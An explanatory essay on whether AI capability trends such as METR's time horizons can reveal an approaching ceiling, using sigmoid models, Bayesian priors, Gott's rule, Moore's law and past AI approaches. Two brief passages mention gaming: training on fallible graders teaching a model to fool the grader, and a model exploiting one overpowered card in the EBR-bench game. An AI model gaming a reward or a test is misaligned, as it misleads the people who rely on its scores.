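Forecasters know the growth rate of time horizons only roughly. On METR's original tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days for the trend since 2019 and 129 to 211 days for the trend since 2023. If growth can be measured to within 20%, slowing can't be detected until the level y reaches about a fifth of the ceiling K. An unbroken trend therefore rules out only ceilings below about five times the present level. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fivefold rise takes just over eight months, so a chart could show no slowing even if the trend would reach the ceiling in nine months.

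Even this is somewhat generous, because a growth rate is averaged over a period, and for much of that period the level was lower and growth was faster. If the forecaster measures growth over a stretch in which the level rose fivefold, the average falls by 20% only when y reaches 38% of K. The observation then rules out only ceilings below 2.6 times the present level.

Once the slowing is visible, little time is left before growth levels off. On a logistic curve, going from a fifth of the ceiling to half of it takes two of the original doubling times, and going from a fifth to four fifths takes four. At the latest pace, that is about 7 months and 14 months, respectively.

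The factor of five also depends on growth being logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies S-shaped curves in general. On some of them, the ceiling has no effect until growth is halfway to it. On the Gompertz curve, another standard S-shape, the growth rate is proportional to ln(K/y), so it falls from the start. The table shows the results of the same 20% test for each curve.

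| Curve | Ceilings that "no slowing seen" rules out |
|---|---|
| No effect until half the ceiling, then growth falls in a straight line | Below 1.7 times the present level |
| Logistic | Below 5 times |
| Gompertz, after a hundredfold rise | Below 100 million times |

On the first curve, even perfect data from before the halfway point would not help estimate the ceiling, because every ceiling more than twice the present level produces exactly the same numbers. Sandberg and colleagues describe two simulated epidemics in which a tenth of the population catches the disease under one set of conditions and the rest under another. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge widely, because the early cases carry almost no information about the larger group. Something similar could happen in AI if the tasks that are easiest to train for improve first.

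### When seeing no limit is evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober used the law of likelihood to examine the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which people often use to answer arguments from silence. The law holds that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the observation is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Sober considered biologists who fail to find a fossil intermediate between two species. The failure is slightly more probable if the species have no common ancestor, so it is evidence against a common ancestor. But the evidence is weak, because few organisms fossilise and people find few of the fossils, so the biologists would probably have found nothing either way.

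The same test works for ceilings. Suppose the measured growth rate has a standard error of 10%, and a forecaster reports slowing when the measured rate is more than 20% below the earlier rate. If growth follows a logistic curve, the chance that the forecaster reports no slowing depends on how far away the ceiling is.

| Ceiling, relative to the present level | True fall in growth so far | Chance of seeing no slowing | How strongly "no slowing" favours no ceiling over this one |
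|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 0.1% | About 700 to 1 |
| 3 times | 33% | 9% | 11 to 1 |
| 5 times | 20% | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 times | 10% | 84% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 times | 1% | 97% | 1.01 to 1 |

An unbroken trend is good evidence against a ceiling at twice the present level of performance, because a limit that close would probably have shown by now. It is worthless as evidence against a ceiling at a hundred times the present level, which we wouldn't expect to see signs of yet.

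The opposite argument, that this curve will soon flatten because every curve does, fails the same test. Even if every curve flattens eventually, that is equally true whether the ceiling is three times the present level or three million times, so it isn't evidence that the flattening will come soon. The supply of oil, for example, is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but Sandberg and colleagues found that production had kept growing and that these forecasts had failed fairly consistently. An argument that a curve will flatten soon needs other evidence, such as how long earlier approaches ran before they stalled.

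### The prior does most of the work

Estimating the probability of a high ceiling requires a prior, the probabilities a forecaster assigns before looking at the evidence. Two priors seem reasonable when little is known. A log-uniform prior from 1 to a million times the present level gives every tenfold range within those limits the same probability. A Pareto prior with an exponent of 1 gives a probability of 1/k that the ceiling is more than k times the present level.

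Under the log-uniform prior, four of the six tenfold ranges lie above 100 times the present level, so the chance of a ceiling that high is 4/6, or 67%. The lack of slowing rules out ceilings below five times the present level. This removes 0.7 of a tenfold range (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7) and raises the chance to 4 / (6 − 0.7), or about 75%. Under the Pareto prior, the chance rises from 1% to 5%.

| Prior | Chance of a ceiling above 100 times, before | After | Median ceiling, before | After |
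|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 67% | 75% | 1,000 times | 2,200 times |
| Pareto | 1% | 5% | 2 times | 10 times |

Two forecasters who see the same unbroken trend and update correctly can still be 70 percentage points apart about the ceiling. They also disagree about the near future, since after the update the first gives a 19% chance that the ceiling is between 5 and 50 times the present level, and the second gives 90%.

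The log-uniform answer also depends on the range's arbitrary upper end, and moving that end changes the answer far more than the evidence does. If the range stopped at a thousand times the present level instead of a million, the chance of a ceiling above 100 times the present level would be 33% before the update and 43% after it.

Sandberg and colleagues think the Pareto prior makes some sense, because someone who knows nothing about the ceiling can judge its scale only from the present level. Under this prior, the best guess for the ceiling is twice the present level. Logistic curves fitted to early data tend to give the same answer, since their inflection point is at half the ceiling and a fit often puts it close to the latest data point. But the true ceiling regularly turns out to be much higher, so they recommend treating an early estimate as a lower bound. If there is reason to think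 the ceiling starts to slow growth strongly at low levels, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound instead.

A forecast published in July 2020 used a logistic model of the COVID-19 pandemic and predicted 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

### Gott's argument from the age of a trend

The Pareto prior also appears in a well-known argument about how long things last. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls reasoning that he had come at no special moment, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its life. If so, its remaining life would be between one third of its age and three times its age. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down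 20 years later.

In general, if the fraction of a thing's life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then

probability (future ≥ Y × past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

Anything has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance that its remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Applying the same rule to performance levels instead of durations gives the Pareto prior from the example above.

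METR's chart begins with GPT-2, from February 2019, so the trend is 7.8 years old. Gott's formula gives it an 89% chance of lasting at least another year and a 50% chance of lasting between 2.6 and 23 more years. The 95% interval, from about ten weeks to 304 years, is too wide to be of much use. The results also depend on which trend is used. The faster pace that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 is only 2.7 years old, so its chance of lasting at least another year is 73%.

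Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper came out in 1993. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within their predicted 95% intervals. The test was easy to pass, because the interval for a play that had already run for a year stretched from nine more days to 39 more years.

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects the derivation of Gott's formula. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he agrees that half of the things observed at random moments are in the first half of their lives, but argues that this holds only before anyone looks at their ages. Once a forecaster knows the age, Caves says, they should start with a prior for the total duration and rule out any duration shorter than that age. This gives Gott's formula only if the prior density is proportional to 1/T², where T is the total duration. Such a prior has no typical lifetime,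 so Caves accepts the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

Dogs do have a typical lifetime. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and picked out the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

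Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a weaker version. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two of them erupting, with signs showing that one started minutes ago and the other years ago. It seems reasonable to expect the older eruption to last longer. They add that Gott never meant his rule to override real information about lifetimes. Sober had objected that whether an observer arrives at a random moment is an empirical question, and that someone without data should get some. Monton and Kierland reply that data are sometimes unavailable, and that a forecaster may need an estimate in the meantime.

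For trends in AI, even the weaker version has two problems. First, some time scales are known, because companies can't raise the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning above 100%, or increase their spending faster than their income forever. Second, the moment of observation isn't random. Gott said that the rule doesn't apply at a wedding, where the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Similarly, forecasters study the faster pace because it recently began. The age of a trend is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but forecasters usually know more.

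### A forecast of a plateau and the data that followed

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's chart might already be flattening. They fitted a logistic curve, a type of sigmoid, to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had earlier said that a sigmoid fit would put the inflection point far in the future.

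The sigmoid fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error is 12 seconds for a two-minute horizon and 12 minutes for a two-hour one, so the second counts 3,600 times as much when squared. A few models from 2025 therefore largely determined the shape of the sigmoid.

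Their second model treats a system's horizon as a product of two parts:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own sigmoid over time. Base ability comes from the main training run, and reasoning ability from the later training that began with OpenAI's o1. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

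Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of many sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, each representing one technology, keeps rising until the last one flattens. A trend may therefore stay unbroken because new methods keep arriving, even while each method is close to its ceiling. They acknowledged that their model predicts a plateau because it leaves out any further breakthrough, that they had tested it only on the data used to fit it, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

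Later results allow a test of both forecasts. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizon in June 2025 was below the two and a quarter hours that GPT-5 reached that August, so the single sigmoid implied a ceiling of about five hours at most. Cotra noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval was slightly above five. By November, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. Dividing by 2.3, to allow for the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered, still leaves 17 hours, which is far above the five-hour ceiling, so the single sigmoid was clearly wrong.

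The two-part model did better, but probably failed too. If its predicted horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onwards, it was about six hours in June 2026. By then both abilities were at least halfway to their limits, so neither could more than double again. The horizon could therefore at most quadruple, which put the ceiling below about 24 hours. A horizon of 17 hours would fit under that ceiling, but 40 hours is well above it.

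The old exponential also missed. A seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives about eight hours for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. That was too low, whereas Ge and colleagues had warned that the exponential could be too high. Their broader point that the data available in early 2026 could not determine the shape of the curve has held up better than either forecast. It still applies at the new level, because a logistic curve with a ceiling anywhere above about 200 hours would look much the same so far.

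### Bends that earlier data cannot show

Growth that follows an S-curve at least slows gradually. Some performance curves bend sharply instead. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves as a series of ordinary scaling laws joined at "breaks". With one break, the formula is

error = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input being increased, such as computing power or training data. The constant a is the error that would remain with unlimited input, so it represents the ceiling on performance, and b sets the overall scale. The exponent c₀ determines how fast the error falls before the break. The break comes at x = d, c₁ is the change in slope there, and smaller values of f make the bend sharper.

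In an invented example, a is 0, c₀ is 0.1 and c₁ is −0.1, so the error falls steadily until the break and then stops falling. The table shows how far the error is above the old trend at different inputs.

| Input, relative to the break | Gradual bend (f = 1) | Sharp bend (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.0% | under 0.001% |
| One half | 4.1% | 0.001% |
| Ten times | 27% | 26% |

A developer using half the training compute at which the sharp bend occurs would have to measure the error to within one part in 100,000 to see any sign of the bend. If training compute grows fourfold a year, this developer's progress will end in six months, even though the trend so far looks unbroken.

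Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to smaller training runs and predicting larger ones. Of the five formulas they compared, it gave the best predictions on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, and no other formula was best on more than 14% of either. So curves with more than one slope seem common, at least when researchers vary one input under controlled conditions. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also describes many curves that stay flat near the starting performance before improving.

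The formula predicts well only when the data reach the break in the curve. Caballero and colleagues trained a very small network to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each amount of training data. The error fell slowly until about 415 examples, then much faster. To predict the later part of the curve, they needed results from runs with at least 720 examples. Even with noiseless simulated data, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs, they needed data up to 415 examples, almost exactly at the break. They concluded that if a sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest run, no existing method can predict what comes after it.

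An unbroken trend can't rule out a sudden end to progress or a sudden improvement. Someone who had stopped at 400 examples could easily have mistaken the network's slow progress for its limit, just before it began to learn addition quickly.

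## How earlier approaches met their limits, and what limits are proposed now

A performance curve may not show that a break in the trend is near, so a forecaster who wants to know about limits also needs other evidence. One source is the history of technology, in which many approaches have run into limits and many predicted limits have not appeared.

### Whether technologies follow S-curves

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the technology S-curve in his book *Innovation* (1986). He claimed that performance rises slowly when research on a technology begins, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears a physical limit. He advised companies to move to a new technology before the old one flattened. The advice only works if managers can recognise the flattening.

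Clayton Christensen tested the idea in 1992 on the disk-drive industry, which had detailed records. In the first of two papers, he found that individual components followed S-curves, but that the curves flattened at far higher levels for some companies than for others. Companies that switched to new components early gained no advantage. He suggested that progress on a component sometimes stopped because managers judged it mature and stopped investing. The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers had an advantage in new designs for the whole drive, but not in new components.

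Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005) studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance did not follow a single S-curve. It typically stayed flat for years and then rose sharply. Rival technologies could also overtake each other more than once. LCD monitors first overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001.

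In a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested whether S-curves can forecast, using records of 25 technologies, including light bulbs, batteries and printers. They hid the last five years of each record, fitted several models to the rest and compared the predictions with what had happened. Their own model, "step and wait", predicts the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes. The table shows the models' median errors as percentages, converted from a logarithmic scale.

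| Forecasting rule | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step and wait | 22% |
| No change | 27% |
| Logistic curve | 31% |
| Gompertz curve | 36% |
| Exponential growth | 57% |

A forecast of no change had lower error than both S-curves and exponential growth. When the researchers gave the models extra information, such as a technology's age and its number of competitors, the step-and-wait model still had the lowest error on this measure, but on a second measure it only tied with three of the smooth curves. All the models' forecasts for LEDs were off by a factor of three or more.

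The success of the no-change rule doesn't carry over to AI, because most of these technologies improved slowly. The long waits between improvements are more relevant. They averaged about 20 years for incandescent bulbs and 14 for gas-discharge lamps, so ten years without improvement were poor evidence that either technology had reached its limit.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead. People have been predicting the end of this trend for decades. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* and Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* describe several early predictions, and Scientific American's *Moore's Law* contains one from 2012.

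| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 and 1986 | Manufacturers will soon be unable to print smaller circuits with light | They still print with light, at much shorter wavelengths |
| Mid-1990s | Factories costing over $1 billion show that technical barriers are close | In 2022 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced one costing $33 billion |
| 2012 | Trouble in about ten years | The TSMC factory was due to start making a smaller generation of chips in 2025 |

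Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's law was "always 10 years away", according to The Chipletter's *Moore on Moore*. Moore himself said that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead before some kind of wall, but that the walls kept receding.

The limit on printing with light shows how a correct calculation can produce a wrong forecast. McKenzie (2023) gives the formula for the smallest feature that a lens can project:

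smallest feature = 0.61 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. Early machines used blue light of 436 nanometres and an aperture of 0.16, which gives a limit of 1,660 nanometres. Later ones used ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 0.93, which gives 127. The newest machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. The formula held throughout, but anyone who used it to forecast the end of the trend also had to assume that engineers couldn't change the light or the lens.

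Some parts of the trend did slow. For about half a century, computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.57 years, but after 2000 they doubled only about every 2.6 years. The gain over a decade fell from 83-fold to 14-fold. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, stalled more abruptly. It had doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s to 2002, when Intel's chief technology officer forecast 30 gigahertz by 2010. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in November 2004, and almost ten years later standard processors hadn't reached twice that speed.

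Past clock speeds showed no sign that growth would stop, but the power processors used per unit of area did. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed an Intel research laboratory, showed a chart of this figure for each generation of processors, with a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle marked for comparison. Faster chips were becoming too hot to cool. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and AI developers turned to graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. Total computing power therefore kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising.

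The number of transistors per chip kept to its trend for longer. Chip designers say that progress fell below Moore's pace around 2010, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*. In 2023 there was still room to pack transistors more closely. McKenzie notes that "2 nanometre" is a marketing name and that the transistors on such chips are nearly 50 nanometres apart. Reducing that spacing to 2 nanometres, about the width of ten silicon atoms, would fit 625 times as many transistors in the same area, or about nine more doublings. Engineers may never get that close, but the calculation gives an upper limit for flat chips that nobody could have got from the trend.

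Moore's law is also unusual because companies used it as a target when planning their products. Mollick (2006) notes that this made it a leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its long survival is therefore weaker evidence about trends that nobody is trying to keep on schedule.

### Four earlier approaches in AI

In the 1960s, some researchers hoped to build intelligent machines from perceptrons, simple neural networks that learn from examples. A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂ and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ. It cannot learn to answer yes when exactly one input is 1. That would require

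w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this and much more general limits in *Perceptrons* (1969).

This limit was clear from the mathematics, even though improvements in performance had not slowed. It applied only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and adding a second layer removes it. Minsky and Papert knew this but wrongly suspected that studying networks with more layers would be "sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train such networks, which developers still use.

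Expert systems were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to choose the parts for customers' orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them needed changing every year.

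Expert systems were limited by the cost of maintaining them. XCON did its job well, so a chart of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the early work on expert systems, had called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck before the commercial boom began. Methods that learned from data gradually replaced hand-written rules over the next two decades, though no single one took over. Nobody measured progress across the field, so it is hard to say whether the overall trend paused.

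Speech recognition had a good record of improvement before progress flattened. From the 1980s the leading programs used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states and estimate how likely each state is to produce a given sound. Robert Fortner wrote in 2010 that accuracy had flat-lined in 2001, well short of human levels. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced the part of the system that matched sounds to states with a deep neural network. On a test of recorded phone calls, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016 Microsoft's error rate on similar calls was about 6%, which the company considered equal to that of professional transcribers.

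The old approach had not quite reached its limit in 2011. With 2,000 hours of training speech instead of 309, it matched the new method by getting 18.6% of the words wrong, but this took more than six times as much data. As in Go, a small experiment had given early warning of the successor, when researchers at the University of Toronto got good results from deep networks on a small speech test in 2009.

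In machine translation the gap was much shorter. Phrase-based systems used existing translations to learn which short phrases corresponded, then assembled them into sentences. On one English-to-German test, the University of Edinburgh's phrase-based system improved only from 20.3 to 21.5 between 2013 and 2016 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations on a 100-point scale. A neural system scored 18.9 in 2015, so comparing only the best scores that year would have made neural translation look like the weaker approach. Edinburgh's own neural system reached 24.7 a year later, and Google switched its translation service to neural networks in late 2016.

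### Data, power, chips and money

Some of the limits proposed for today's approach are on inputs, such as the supply of text for training language models. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

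The formula for training compute shows where such dates come from. Compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. Keeping that ratio gives

compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Training a model on 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 1,350 times the estimated compute of GPT-4. If training compute grows fourfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers will reach that amount in 2028. Because compute rises with the square of the data, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text changes the date by only 3.3 years. Training on each text four times, which experiments suggest is nearly as good as having new text, delays the date by two years.

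In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each input would allow by 2030. The table gives its central estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Input or limit | Largest training run possible by 2030 (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 times |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 45,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 times |
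| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.5 million times |

Electricity was the tightest limit. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a training run would reach that limit around the end of 2029. The limits are on what companies could build by a certain date, so they rise as utilities build power stations and manufacturers build chip factories. Reaching one would slow the growth of training compute to the pace of construction, which could still be fast.

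Cost is harder to treat as a fixed limit. Epoch AI researchers also estimated in 2024 that GPT-4 had cost about $40 million to train and that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a run would cost about $1.3 billion in 2027 and $18 billion in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford such a run if their present revenue continued. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and most of the cost of serving customers, which the same money must also cover.

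All these calculations assume that progress will keep coming mainly from training larger models. Developers have instead put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning. This training still needs chips and electricity, but a shortage of human text limits it less because models generate much of the material themselves.

### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In December, Sutskever told a conference that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there was only one internet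 to supply training data. Many commentators concluded that progress in AI had stalled.

Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it a modest improvement. By then o3 had already made large gains in mathematics and grid puzzles, and broad capability indices kept rising faster than before 2024.

Sutskever claimed that one way of improving models was running out and that researchers would have to find another, a narrower claim than the one people remember. Researchers already had another way in reasoning models. Even the narrower claim may have been too strong. In October 2026, Todd judged that four sources of progress were all still working: pre-training, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better software for running them as agents. OpenAI credits advances in both pre-training and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't say how much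 each contributed.

### Tasks that software cannot check

In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers that reinforcement learning rewards. To judge a business plan or a research proposal, developers have to rely on people or another model, and both make mistakes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's answers to a hard task are good 2% of the time, and that a grader approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The share of approved answers that are really good is

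0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 16%

A checker that approves every good answer and only 0.1% of bad ones raises the share of approved answers that are good to 95%. If half the model's answers are good, that share is 90% even with the unreliable grader. Poor grading therefore does the most damage on the hardest tasks, where success is rare and most of the reward goes to bad answers. Training would still favour good answers on average, but it would also teach the model whatever tends to fool the grader.

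This could limit progress on work that calls for judgement, where METR found in November that models were still weak. But the limit depends on the quality of grading, which can improve. A better model may be a better grader, and proof-checking software such as Lean can now check much of the mathematics that once needed a human referee. It is unclear how well either would work for questions whose answers take years to confirm.

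### Learning from experience

People get better at a job by doing it, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. The model can still keep notes and reread them. Some researchers think notes will never be enough and that the current approach therefore can't replace experienced workers.

Epoch AI built a test of this called EBR-bench. Models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. Only the last playthroughs count towards the score, so a model can use the earlier ones to experiment. One playthrough takes an experienced player two to four hours.

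Epoch AI published the first results on July 1 in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Models repeated the same mistakes, did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs, and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started at a higher level. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage and a random player lost 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The models also tried few of the 32 basic kinds of deck, although the choice of deck could double the best possible score. Giving them a guide with an expert's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

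Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what their training had covered, but warned that a better setup might get more out of them. In that setup, software regularly summarizes the game's history because each model can hold only a certain amount of text. Changing how often it did this raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. An outside audit in July also found that the setup probably understated the models' ability to learn.

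GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's summary of that researcher's reports. Like the best human player, it had found a way to exploit one very powerful card. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players avoid most of the skills the game was meant to test. Even so, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the top human players. Only 13 people finished the experiment, so the comparison group was small.

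Epoch AI measures learning during the games by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two and has to do well immediately, because a high score alone doesn't prove that the model learned anything. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Giving models 18 playthroughs instead of 10 made little further difference.

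GPT-6 Astra used few moves on ARC-AGI-3, which supports the same conclusion. ARC Prize points out that the number of moves measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game. These games are much shorter than a job, though. Evidence so far suggests that models can learn usefully from hours of experience through notes, but there is little evidence about whether this works over months.

### The ceiling of an approach and the ceiling of the field

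The strongest reason to doubt a proposed limit is that forecasters have often judged a technology by its current form. Those who expected chipmakers to reach the limits of printing chips with light underestimated how much the light and lenses could change, and commentators in late 2024 treated pre-training as the whole of AI. The models of July 2026 couldn't learn *Earthborne Rangers* from practice, but other models could by October.

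However, single-layer perceptrons could not do what their supporters hoped, speech recognition barely improved for a decade, and processor clock speeds never resumed their earlier growth. The best warnings identified a specific cause, such as heat or the mathematics of a single layer. Warnings based only on the size of a budget were much less reliable. Failed predictions of a limit also make better stories than correct ones, so people may remember too few of the approaches that stalled.

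Both sides can be right because they are often forecasting different things. A field's record is the best result from any approach, so it keeps rising if a successor arrives before the old approach stalls. Neural translation arrived almost early enough to keep the record rising. In speech recognition, the wait for a successor was about ten years, and researchers had no widely known way to train networks with more layers until 17 years after Minsky and Papert's proof.

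Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the present approach will stall within five years, and a 50% chance that, if it does, a successor will take over without a long pause. The chance of a long pause is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Someone who gives a 40% chance of a stall may therefore agree with someone who gives an 80% chance that the field will keep progressing. The chance that a successor will arrive quickly is harder to estimate than the chance of a stall, because the few past cases vary so much. AI now has far more money and talent than it did in 1969 or 2001, and AI systems help with the research, both of which should shorten the search for a successor. But if nearly everyone is working on the same approach, fewer people may be developing an alternative when it stalls.

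The answer also depends on how broadly the forecaster defines an approach. If the approach is training ever larger models to predict text, it may already have needed reasoning models to supplement it in 2024. If the approach is deep learning with ever more computing power, it has kept improving since AlexNet in 2012. A broadly defined approach can include new methods, so it is less likely to stall, but its past success is weaker evidence that any one of those methods will keep working. Before giving a probability that AI will hit a ceiling, a forecaster should therefore say which methods would count as a continuation of the approach and how long a pause would count as a stall.
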